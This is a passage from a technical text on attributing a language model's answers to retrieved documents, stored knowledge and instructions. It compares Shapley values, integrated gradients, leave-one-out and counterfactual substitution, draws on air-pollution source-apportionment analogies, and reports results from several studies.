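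### Following a path from nothing to everything

Emissions can rise gradually, while the methods described so far only switch sources on and off. Dunker (2015), in *Path-integral method for the source apportionment of photochemical pollutants*, gives each source *m* a scaling factor λ_m that runs from 0, with the source absent, to 1, at its full emissions. At each small step along the way, the simulation computes how sensitive the pollutant's concentration *c* is to each factor. A source's contribution is its sensitivity multiplied by its increase, added up over the whole path P:

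S_m = ∫_P (∂c/∂λ_m) dλ_m

The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the two end points, because integrating a rate of change recovers the total change. The starting point does not have to be zero. Dunker starts from a natural background level of ozone and divides the amount that human activity adds to it. An auditor can likewise divide the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the hotel example.

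How the credit is divided depends on the path. The price of 224 euros, for example, requires both the document and the instruction. Suppose for illustration that the output is the product of their two scaling factors. If both factors rise together, each source gets half the credit. If the document's factor rises to its full value first, the output stays at zero until the instruction's factor starts to rise, so the instruction gets all the credit.

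Dunker showed how much the choice of path affects ozone apportionment by simulating three days of urban air with five categories of human sources. When all emissions rose in proportion, road vehicles made the largest contribution for most of the simulation. On a path that corresponds to controlling volatile organic compounds before nitrogen oxides, industry usually ranked first and road vehicles third, and fuel combustion had a negative contribution throughout. There are infinitely many paths and therefore infinitely many apportionments. Dunker argues that each path represents a strategy for cutting emissions, so a government that has chosen a strategy has only one apportionment to consider. An auditor dividing responsibility for a model's answer usually has no such strategy to determine the path.

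Integrated gradients, a method for explaining neural networks, uses the same integral. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the emissions with the numbers that a network takes as input. They move in a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This is Dunker's proportional path. The method has been traced to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the parallel history of SHAP, a widely used tool that brought the ordinary Shapley value into machine learning.

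The Shapley value can also be seen as a path method. Each order of adding sources is a path that raises one factor fully before starting the next, and the Shapley value averages over these paths. Leave-one-out uses only the last step of a path, and a different path for each source, so its scores need not sum to the total. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that, for a linear model with a baseline of zero, deletion, integrated gradients and two related methods give exactly the Shapley values.

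When sources interact, different methods can divide the output very differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the entire output to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

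Ammonium nitrate behaves the same way, since its amount is the smaller of 8 moles of nitrogen dioxide and 3 moles of ammonia. Integrated gradients would assign all of it to the ammonia, while the Shapley value would assign half to each. The two rules converge if each source is split into many small pieces that are added in random order. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that, under mild conditions, the average over such paths approaches the integrated gradients result.

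Path methods fit language models less well than they fit chemistry, where an input such as a factory's emissions can physically be halved. Software can scale the vectors that represent a document's tokens, but the scaled vectors no longer correspond to any text. Parametric memory has no scaling factor. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) uses integrated gradients only for the search model that selects the documents. It uses Shapley values for the model that writes the answer, partly because they do not require access to that model's internals.

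### Tests on retrieved documents

The case for Shapley values is clearest when sources are redundant. Suppose documents A and B are identical and C is irrelevant. Leave-one-out scores all three at zero, and anyone who therefore discarded both A and B would lose the whole answer. Shapley values give A and B half each. A linear equation fitted to random deletions also gives two copies half each. With five copies and no penalty on the weights, however, it gives each copy only a sixteenth, so together they get 31%.

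Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPLEY CONTEXT PRUNING*, report the same failure in an analysis of duplicated sentences, where leave-one-out scores fell to nearly zero but Shapley values did not. However, they built their method to shorten prompts, and its values come from a small separate network, not from direct measurements of a language model's behaviour. They trained this network to rank sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting an answer above unmarked ones, so its scores are closer to measuring support for an answer than influence on the model's output.

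Treating copies equally has the side effect of paying a publisher more for supplying duplicates. If two publishers each supply one copy of a fact, each earns half. If one of them adds a second copy, its share rises to two thirds, and each further copy adds less.

*Fair Document Valuation* tested Shapley values on Amazon product reviews. The researchers chose 24 products and wrote two questions about each. For every question, software retrieved eight reviews, and GPT-4o summarised them. GPT-4o also rated how much relevant information each summary covered, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged four ratings. To obtain exact Shapley values, they repeated the summarising and rating for all 255 non-empty combinations of the eight reviews, which cost about $1.30 per question.

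For one question about a game controller's quality, a review saying that a working controller had replaced a faulty one from another seller was worth 1.83 points, compared with 0.17 for a review that mostly praised the fast delivery.

Their Cluster Shapley method reduces computation by grouping similar reviews. It represents each review's meaning as a vector and groups reviews whose vectors lie within a chosen distance of each other. It then computes exact Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value equally among its members. For the controller question, using six groups reduced the number of combinations from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price and said little else had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53, and the method gave both 0.58.

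The table compares the methods with the exact values across all 48 questions. The average review was worth 1.08 points.

| Method | Average error (points) | Average percentage error | Cost relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among the reviews | 0.33 | 158% | 0 |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 32% | 0 |
| Cluster Shapley, very broad groups | 0.23 | 26% | 0.02 |
| Cluster Shapley, narrow groups | 0.09 | 12% | 0.60 |

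The researchers emphasise the 158% as evidence that equal splits are unfair. Measured in points, though, an equal split was slightly more accurate than a split by relevance. The large percentage probably comes from reviews with values near zero, where even a small overestimate is many times the correct value. Cluster Shapley does better on both measures. Its advantage over random sampling was greatest when few combinations could be evaluated, and it disappeared above about 150 combinations.

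Another limit of the experiment is that it distributes a summary's entire rating among the reviews, so instructions and memory cannot receive any of it. This may be nearly right for summaries of customer reviews, but it would be wrong for a question such as what the capital of Sweden is, which a model can answer from memory.

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, applied leave-one-out to a less factual task. They gave language models the titles and abstracts of eight machine-learning papers and asked for a research idea with a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a validation plan. Then they deleted one paper at a time and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's predictions for the same text shifted. For each part of the idea, they counted the paper whose removal caused the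 largest shift as leading that part.

One or two papers led all four parts in 79.3% of the ideas, and a single paper led all four in 39.5%. In one idea with different leading papers, one paper accounted for 69.5% of the total shift in the motivation and another for 84.8% of the shift in the approach. When the same model wrote two ideas from the same eight papers, the same paper led a given part in 38.7% to 43.2% of pairs, compared with 12.5% if the leading papers were chosen at random.

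Position also had a strong effect. After Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, whichever came first still received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model. No other position received more than 16.4%, so a publisher paid by this measure would earn more for being listed first. Models may really rely more on the first paper, but deleting it also moves all the others forward, which may change the predictions regardless of what the paper contained.

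Like the review values, these percentages leave out instructions and memory. Wang and colleagues add that the scores don't establish where an idea came from or fully capture interactions between papers.

### The cost in model runs

Exact Shapley values are affordable for three sources and out of reach for a hundred. Each additional source doubles the number of combinations.

| Method | Runs for *n* sources | Example |
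|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 9 for eight documents |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 256 for eight documents |
| Exact Shapley values for *m* groups | 2ᵐ | 64 for eight documents in six groups |
| Sampling by Randl and colleagues | 10n, or 2ⁿ if that is smaller | 80 for eight documents |
| ContextCite | Chosen by the auditor | 32 for 98 sentences |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, whatever *n* is | The same for one document or eight |

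A run may only rescore an existing answer, or it may require new text. *Fair Document Valuation* needed a new summary and four ratings for each combination of documents. The paper estimates that computing exact values for the 400 million monthly queries of the AI search engine Perplexity would have cost over $520 million a month at GPT-4o's prices.

The usual shortcut is to sample random orders instead of using all of them. Chen and colleagues sample 50 orders of about ten sentences and prove a bound on the error. If values range from 0 to 1, their formula puts every estimate from 50 orders within about 0.49 of the true value with 95% confidence, apart from errors in the value network. This bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. Tightening it to 0.05 would take roughly 4,800 orders, or 48,000 evaluations, but ten sentences have only 1,024 combinations, so an auditor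 with ten sources may as well run them all.

Randl and colleagues sample combinations of documents in complementary pairs, so that if one prompt contains documents 1 and 3, its partner contains all the others. They estimate Shapley values by regression on many random subsets of these runs and average the estimates. This needs no extra model runs, because the regressions reuse the same outputs. With three small open models, they found that documents tended to be either clearly important to an answer or close to irrelevant. When that holds, an auditor can screen out the irrelevant documents with a method that takes little compute, then calculate exact Shapley values for the few that remain.

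*MaxShapley* avoids most of the runs by assuming that an answer's value is the sum of the values of its separate points, and that each point is worth as much as the best document that supplies it. If one document supplies a point with a quality of 0.8 and another with 0.5, they split the first 0.5 equally and the better one gets the remaining 0.3, for shares of 0.55 and 0.25. This handles redundancy well but rules out synergy, because two documents together can never be worth more on a point than the better one alone.

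If integrated gradients uses too few steps along the path, the contributions can add up to more or less than the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for simple sums over evenly spaced steps, this gap is exactly the numerical integration error. Dunker used the same gap to check the ozone results and found that three or four well-chosen points were enough. Matching the total confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence that the chosen path was right.

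### What takes the place of removed text

There are several ways to remove a document from a prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and note that a placeholder could be used instead. Deletion shortens the prompt and moves later documents forward. Zheng and colleagues avoid deletion partly because it changes the positions of documents, and models tend to favour the first and last passages in a prompt.

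Replacing the document with an irrelevant one of the same length keeps the other documents in the same positions. If the claim's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after deletion but only to 0.7 after replacement, a third of the drop after deletion depends on how the auditor removed the text. Replacement has its own effects, because an irrelevant document can distract the model.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by comparing it with every token that could have stood in its place, rather than with a single replacement. The method computes the probability of the original response with each possible token, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that token in that position. The score is the logarithm of the response's probability with the actual token divided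 by this average. It measures how much the actual token raises or lowers the response's probability compared with a typical token. An exact calculation over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation even for one token, and a whole document has vastly more possible replacements.

Removing a source can also produce a prompt unlike any in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images, where a network's score may drop after a deletion simply because the altered picture looks strange. They suspected that it would affect Shapley values more than integrated gradients, because Shapley values require many odd combinations of present and absent inputs.

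Deleting a sentence can leave a later one without its referent, as when "It also has a pool" remains after the sentence naming the hotel has gone. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences in every run, so such gaps will be common. Leave-one-out changes the prompt least but handles redundancy worst. Using whole documents as the sources avoids broken passages, but it can't show which sentence in a document was useful.

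When the system prompt requires a citation and there is no document to cite, the model may refuse to answer. These refusals can distort the no-context baseline, and they also affect Shapley values, because a refusal counts as a probability of zero and the formula uses that zero in calculating every source's share. The auditor should therefore read a sample of newly generated answers for each combination of sources before averaging. If refusals are common, one remedy is to drop the citation rule from every run, including the one with all sources present, though the shares then describe a slightly different assistant from the one customers use.

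## Measuring what comes from stored knowledge

An auditor can run a model without documents, although refusals can spoil the results. Half of the swimming-pool table is hypothetical because the auditor can't run the model with its memory switched off. Editing the weights is not an easy workaround. *SPARK* (2026) warns that the weights that hold a fact are hard to find and change, and that changing them can damage the model's other abilities.

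In a few experimental models, stored knowledge can be partly switched off. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes one that keeps much of its factual knowledge in a separate lookup module. When the researchers suppressed the module's output, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some knowledge evidently sits elsewhere in the network, however. The model was also never trained without the module, so suppressing it may cause errors unrelated to missing facts.

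Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families play survey respondents who had never heard of certain real products and organisations. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". When they asked two of the models directly, both always denied, in role, knowing the real item. But across 88 items with favourable reputations, the five models rated the real ones 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. Some of this gap may come from the real names looking more natural, since the matching was imperfect.

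Auditors therefore rely on substitutes for switching memory off.

| Substitute | What the auditor does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | Asks the question without the retrieved documents | What memory can supply alone |
| New or invented facts | Asks about facts that no training text contained | What the documents supply when memory holds nothing specific |
| Counterfactual substitution | Replaces a fact in the documents with a false variant | Which source prevails when the two disagree |
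| Paired models | Compares models trained with and without the knowledge | The impact of the knowledge, plus any other difference between the models |

None of these directly measures how much memory contributed to an ordinary answer on which the documents and memory agree.

### Asking without the documents

*When Context Misleads* (2026) treats accuracy without documents as a ceiling on what memory can contribute. A model that cannot produce the right answer alone cannot use memory to correct a wrong document. The ceiling depends heavily on the questions. Without documents, the models in that study answered 73% to 93% of questions correctly on the CounterFact benchmark but only 39% to 61% on ConflictBank.

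The ceiling also depends on the instructions. Fasolino (*In RAG We Trust?*, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 37 questions about well-known subjects, with 147 runs under each of three conditions.

| Documents | Instruction | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer from your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Relevant | Answer only from the documents | 77.6% | 12.2% |
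| Irrelevant | Answer only from the documents | 0% | 100% |

An auditor would conclude that memory can supply 84% of the answers if the first row is the baseline, or none of them if the last row is, even though the weights were the same. The choice of baseline also changes the measured effect of the relevant documents, which lowered accuracy by 6 points compared with the first row but raised it by 78 compared with the last. Only the second comparison holds the instruction constant. Fasolino had to change the instruction for the run without documents, because telling the model to answer only from the context makes no sense when there is none.

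Measuring the baseline twice is therefore worthwhile, once under the assistant's own instructions to see what the model supplies from memory, and once with explicit permission to answer from memory to see what it knows. The model's strict obedience here is consistent with the survey experiment, because Fasolino's instruction stopped the model from stating facts, whereas in the survey its knowledge only shifted a rating slightly.

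### Facts the model cannot have learned

An auditor can also choose questions that the model should not be able to answer from memory, instead of removing the documents. These can be questions about facts newer than its training data, for example. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark in which models forecast events, excludes a question for any model whose training data extend past the start of the question's events. *WorldReasoner* also tested models without evidence to check for leaks. Models with recent training data looked misleadingly strong on the questions that the filter would have removed.

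It is hard to prove that a model has never seen a fact. *IdeaScientist* (2026) used research papers dated from January 2026 onwards and asked five models about ten of them by title. The models showed no reliable recall. But a model may remember a paper's method, or a paraphrase of its content, without recalling it from the title. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out contamination.

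Invented facts provide a stronger guarantee. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses questions about fictitious people because no model can have learned about someone who never existed. The dog-policy example used an invented hotel name for the same reason, to measure what the documents would contribute alone.

An experiment by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, suggests that this estimate is slightly biased. They took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each excerpt, replacing its people, places, dates and numbers but keeping the text's structure and the reasoning each question required. A model that answered purely from the text should do equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

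All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. The accuracy of the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over all the questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replaced details, the models' accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But when they got one of these questions wrong in the fictitious version, they gave the answer from the real version only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Memory was evidently helping the models read the familiar texts, not just supplying a competing answer.

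An auditor therefore can't treat the documents' profile as constant, because the same policy document may have a somewhat stronger effect when it concerns a hotel the model knows than when it concerns an invented one. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, accuracy in the models they tested this way fell until about half of the details were fictitious and then partly recovered. A text that mixes familiar names with false facts is unfamiliar and also conflicts with what the model knows.

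### Replacing a fact with a false one

Counterfactual substitution deliberately creates that conflict. Farahani and Johansson studied ATLAS using only questions that it answered correctly both with and without a supporting text, so that both sources could supply an answer. They then put a false answer in the text and measured the change in log(P(false answer)/P(true answer)). Suppose the edit raises the false answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.95 and lowers the true one's from 0.84 to 0.02. The logarithm rises from −4.43 to 3.86, a shift of 8.29. A model that ignored the text would show no shift. They found that ATLAS mostly copied from the text.

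Abbas and colleagues turned the idea into a test of individual claims:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software looks for a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any number that also appears in the question, because the model could read it there.
3. The software replaces that number throughout the passages and their titles with a false one. By default, it moves a date by 18 to 40 years.
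4. The model answers the same question from the altered passages.
5. If the new answer contains the false number, the claim came from the passages. If it contains the original number, the claim came from memory. If it contains neither, the test cannot decide.

The false number helps trace where an answer came from, as the neodymium isotopes did in the power-plant study. When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But the model still gave the correct year for the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, 1977, when the passages said 1952, and it cited three of those passages.

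Abbas and colleagues asked each of six models 800 questions. Depending on the model, 542 to 613 of the answers contained a number that the software could replace.

| Model | Claims from memory | Claims decided | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
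| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, although the intervals for the three largest overlap. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so an auditor cannot assume that one model's rate applies to another. These models are small and several generations old, but the test needs only a model's answers, so an auditor could run it on a current commercial system.

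The rates also depend on how false the false number is.

| Change to a date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The comparison with a tracer fails here because an absurd date makes the model less likely to rely on the passage, whereas a neodymium isotope does not change how a power plant burns coal. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures this effect, and call the quantity "resistance to contradicting evidence". A rate measured with shifts of 18 to 40 years does not predict the rate for shifts of other sizes, just as the effect of a 25% cut in nitrogen dioxide does not predict the effect of an 80% cut.

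The auditor wants the rate at a distance of zero, where the documents are as the customer's assistant found them. The test cannot measure the rate there, because with no change both sources give the same number. The smallest shift comes closest, but the rate may not change smoothly between that shift and zero. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some parts of a network favoured the context and others favoured memory, and the two could swap roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

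The prompt also affects the rate, which rose on Qwen2.5-7B from 5.4% with no worked demonstrations to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of retrieved passages between one and ten made no significant difference.

### Errors in making the substitution

An early version of the test replaced numbers in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage whose text said 2029 might still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that read "2016" from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the error when human annotators disagreed with 18 of the automatic labels, and the unchanged titles had caused 15 of the disagreements. After they corrected it and excluded numbers that appeared in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

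A substitution can also fail to happen. Fasolino's software was supposed to alter up to three passages per question by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. When set to change a number in all three passages, it did so in only 6% of cases, because most passages contained no number it could replace. In an earlier version of the study, a programming error left one altered passage in the baseline, which was supposed to be unaltered. An auditor needs to log every edit and search the whole prompt for surviving copies of the original fact.

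The type of edit also matters. Fasolino's model repeated a false name or number in 15.2% of cases but adopted an inserted negation in only 1.1%, so negations make poor tracers.

Unexpectedly, 25.7% of the records from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model, contained the false number from the passages, the number from the model's memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Less than 1% of the five other models' records contained all three. Implausible dates do not fully explain the objections, which still appeared in 7.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's records when the dates were shifted by only 2 to 5 years.

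Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, because they assert the false number. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, and splitting each one equally between the passages and memory would raise it to 30%. Three annotators also judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority disagreed with the test in 20 cases, and in 18 of those they attributed the claim to memory when the test had labeled it as coming from the passages. Most of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it. The objections are evidence that both sources can be active in a single answer, which a label of "context" or "memory" cannot record.

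### What the model knew and what it used

The substitution test requires generating a new answer for each claim. Abbas and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that would reproduce the test's labels with less computation, and scored ten candidates on the same claims. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
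| Change over the whole sentence when the passages are removed | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out deletion of passages | 0.61 |
| Entailment, a check of whether the passages imply the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which fits a linear equation to random deletions, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, the one model on which they ran it.

The best measure compares the model's predictions at a single position with and without the retrieved passages. Suppose the model gives the token "1977" a probability of 0.80 without the passages and 0.90 with them. The passages barely changed the prediction, which suggests that the token came from memory. A rise from 0.05 to 0.90 would suggest that it came from the passages. Averaging over a sentence makes the difference harder to see, because only one of roughly a dozen tokens is the disputed number.

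An auditor checking an ordinary answer would not know which number to examine. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Entailment checks do no better than chance at separating claims that come from memory from claims that come from the passages. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inherent in the method, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That explanation fits everyday use, where the passages usually do agree, better than it fits their experiment, where the altered passages contradicted every claim that came from memory. A verifier that compared the numbers would have detected the contradictions, but on Qwen2.5-7B the verifier gave claims from memory a higher average score than claims from the passages, 0.33 against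 0.21. The chance-level result therefore also reflects the verifiers' failure to detect changed dates.

Measurements taken only with the passages in the prompt gave almost no information about where an answer came from. Once a passage states the date, the model assigns it a high probability whether or not the date was already stored in its parameters. All the useful information came from the model's predictions before the passages were added.

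This explains why even the best measure is limited. Abbas and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could give the same number without any passages.

| Could the model produce the number alone? | Claims | From memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 | 13.2% |
| No | 205 | 6 | 2.9% |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it had stored the fact. But it still followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 stored facts, so an auditor who attributed all 220 answers to memory would be wrong about 87% of them. The signal tracks whether the model has stored a fact, not whether it used that fact to answer. It is weakest among stored facts, where the auditor needs it most, with the AUROC falling to 0.651.

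The six claims in the second row show that the no-context baseline is not a strict upper limit on what the model can recall from memory either. Passages on the right subject may have prompted the model to recall dates that it did not recall from the question alone, although with so few cases, some may be labelling errors.

### Models trained with and without the knowledge

The most direct way to remove a fact from memory is to train a model that never had it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the effect of a training document *x* as a difference between two averages:

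mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training set] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training set]

Here *f* is a model trained on a random subset of the data, M(f, x) is its performance on *x*, and E is the average over many such models. If the models trained on the document predict its text with an average accuracy of 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the document's effect is 0.6. This effect is an impact, measured for training data instead of the prompt.

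Training many models takes a lot of compute, but *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained in the same way on complementary halves of the data, gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. The estimate is noisy because it also includes chance variation from the one split and the two training runs.

Removing one training document raises the same redundancy problem as removing one retrieved document. Many web pages state that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden, so removing any one of them would have a measured effect close to zero. To measure memory as a source, a developer has to remove every copy of the knowledge from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for one scientific topic. The models trained on the filtered data lacked the knowledge but could use it when a prompt supplied it.

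Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed knowledge more broadly. They trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders. This was meant to let the model learn how sentences work without learning who did what, although the software missed 10% to 13% of the names. Without documents, that model's accuracy on factual questions was close to random. When it could read retrieved Wikipedia passages, it outperformed the model trained with the names intact, scoring 44.9% against 35.7% on one set of questions.

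Subtracting one score from the other would give memory an impact of −9 percentage points. Memory may well do some harm here by competing with the passages. But training on placeholders also seems to teach a model to rely on the text it is given, so the two models differ in how they use text as well as in what they have stored. The subtraction cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Adding knowledge to an existing model disturbs it less. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an experiment that used one small collection of texts for both further training and retrieval. Further training alone performed nearly as well as retrieval, and the two complemented each other.

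This design can fill in the cases that were missing from the swimming-pool example. Suppose a model answers questions about a collection with these invented accuracies:

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After further training | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The documents add 0.70 if they come first and 0.20 if memory comes first, for an average of 0.45. Memory adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.10 if the documents come first, for an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 0.80, so the Shapley shares are 56% for the documents and 44% for memory. The auditor can observe all four numbers.

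The calculation covers only the knowledge that further training added, so it cannot apportion an answer about Stockholm, which the model learned about in its original training. *The Geometry of Ignorance* describes the ideal comparison for such knowledge as a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the subject. Nobody has such a model for a commercial assistant, and the paper concludes that there is "no true oracle for parametric knowledge".

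### Testing attribution methods on twins

Trinh and colleagues studied how attribution scores change when a model learns what its documents contain. They fine-tuned copies of three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared them with the originals. Without any context, the original LLaMA3-8B answered 42.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and its fine-tuned copy answered 76.6%.

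Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages. Three were from the fine-tuning texts, which the twin had already learned from, and three were from cybersecurity texts it had never seen.

Trinh and colleagues then tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, with four metrics:

- **Base-model score.** This tests whether the method picks the right passages for the original model. It combines the fraction of the documents' benefit that the top-ranked passages recover alone with the fraction lost when they are removed, by taking the square root of the product. On LLaMA3-8B, the top passage chosen by a method called TracLLM recovered 50% of the benefit alone, and removing it lost 75%, for a score of 0.61.
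- **Ranking agreement.** This compares how a method ranks the passages for the original model and for its twin, with most weight on the top ranks. Identical rankings score 1.
- **Preservation score.** This is the harmonic mean of the first two, so a method cannot do well by being consistently wrong.
- **Source separation.** This is the fraction of passages that a method correctly labels as already in the weights or as new. Trinh and colleagues compute it only for questions that the twin answers correctly without context and the original does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

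Ranking agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 on LLaMA3-8B, depending on the method, and between 0.34 and 0.56 across all three models. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the agreement is weaker than these values suggest. Source separation never exceeded 0.52. Changing the threshold for calling a passage new did not help.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful because, they argue, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its content. That is reasonable if the score is supposed to measure the role of the knowledge, but not if it measures the effect of deleting the passage. If the twin no longer needs a passage, deleting it matters less, so its score should fall. Some of the change in the rankings may also have nothing to do with knowledge, since fine-tuning on any text, or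 noise in the scores, could cause it. Testing a third model, fine-tuned on unrelated texts, would show how much of the change has these other causes.

The labels for source separation are also ambiguous, because they record whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts, not whether the twin used its memory of that passage in a given answer. A twin could have learned a passage and still read the answer from the prompt, as Qwen2.5-7B did for most of the facts it knew. The new passages may not be entirely new either. If the questions have four options, guessing would give 25%, so the original model's 42.2% suggests that it already knew some of the subject. The near-chance scores show that the methods cannot identify which passages a model has learned, but these labels cannot be used to test whether the methods can identify which source it used.

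### Whether a shared fact has a true share

When the documents and memory both contain "Stockholm", there may be no correct share for an auditor to find. One argument that there is one comes from air pollution. If a road and a steel mill emitted chemically identical particles, no receptor model could separate them, but every particle on the filter would still have come from one or the other, so the shares would exist even though they could not be measured. A model's answer also results from a definite computation. If the network copied the word from a document and its stored knowledge played no part, the document produced the answer, even though deleting the document would have changed nothing.

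The retrieved documents and the model's memory can both raise the score of the same token at the same time, and an ordinary transformer has no mixing equation that sets each source's share. The shares could still be definite when only one source was active, but dividing the result when both were active requires a rule.

Counterfactual substitution does not remove this difficulty. It makes the two sources disagree and shows which one the answer follows. But a conflict can itself change what the model does, as the objections from Qwen2.5-14B show. The source that prevails in a conflict may often be the one that produces the answer when there is no conflict, but it need not be.

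An auditor can still report a good deal about the Stockholm answer without assigning each source a percentage. The no-context baseline shows whether the model could have answered from memory. Replacing Stockholm with Milan in the documents shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, and in ATLAS it followed the documents. If a contract with a publisher requires a percentage, the parties have to agree on how to divide credit when either source could have supplied the answer.

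## Measuring what comes from instructions

An instruction can determine whether a model takes a fact from a document or from memory. This changes the share of credit each receives, even though the instruction supplies no content. Splitting the credit for "Stockholm" between the documents and the model's memory leaves none for the system prompt, which seems fair only in the sense that the prompt did not contain the fact.

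Instructions affect a model's output much as weather affects a particle sample. Wind from a steel mill brings more of the mill's particles to the filter, but the wind has no source profile and adds no mass. If an auditor treats instructions as a third emitter anyway, a rule such as Shapley values will still assign them a share.

To measure an instruction's effect, an auditor has to change the instruction and compare the outputs, because reading the answers does not reveal it. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators traced the statements in 1,200 answers to their origins. They attributed 87.0% to retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier statements in the same answer, 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the user's question. The scheme had no category for system instructions. It counted transitional phrases as memory, and refusals such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents"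 as following from the rest of the answer, although a system prompt can cause both.

### A two-by-two test

The simplest adequate design has four conditions, with the documents present or absent and the instruction present or replaced by neutral text. Let y be the percentage of answers with some property. Its first subscript is 1 if the documents are present, and its second is 1 if the instruction is present. Then:

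Effect of documents = ½[(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)]

Effect of instruction = ½[(y₀₁ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₁₀)]

Interaction = (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

A main effect is the effect of one factor, the instruction or the documents, averaged over both settings of the other. The interaction is the amount by which the documents change the instruction's effect.

In this invented example, the travel company tells its assistant to "answer only from the documents". An auditor asks one question about each of 400 hotels and uses counterfactual substitution to see which source the model follows.

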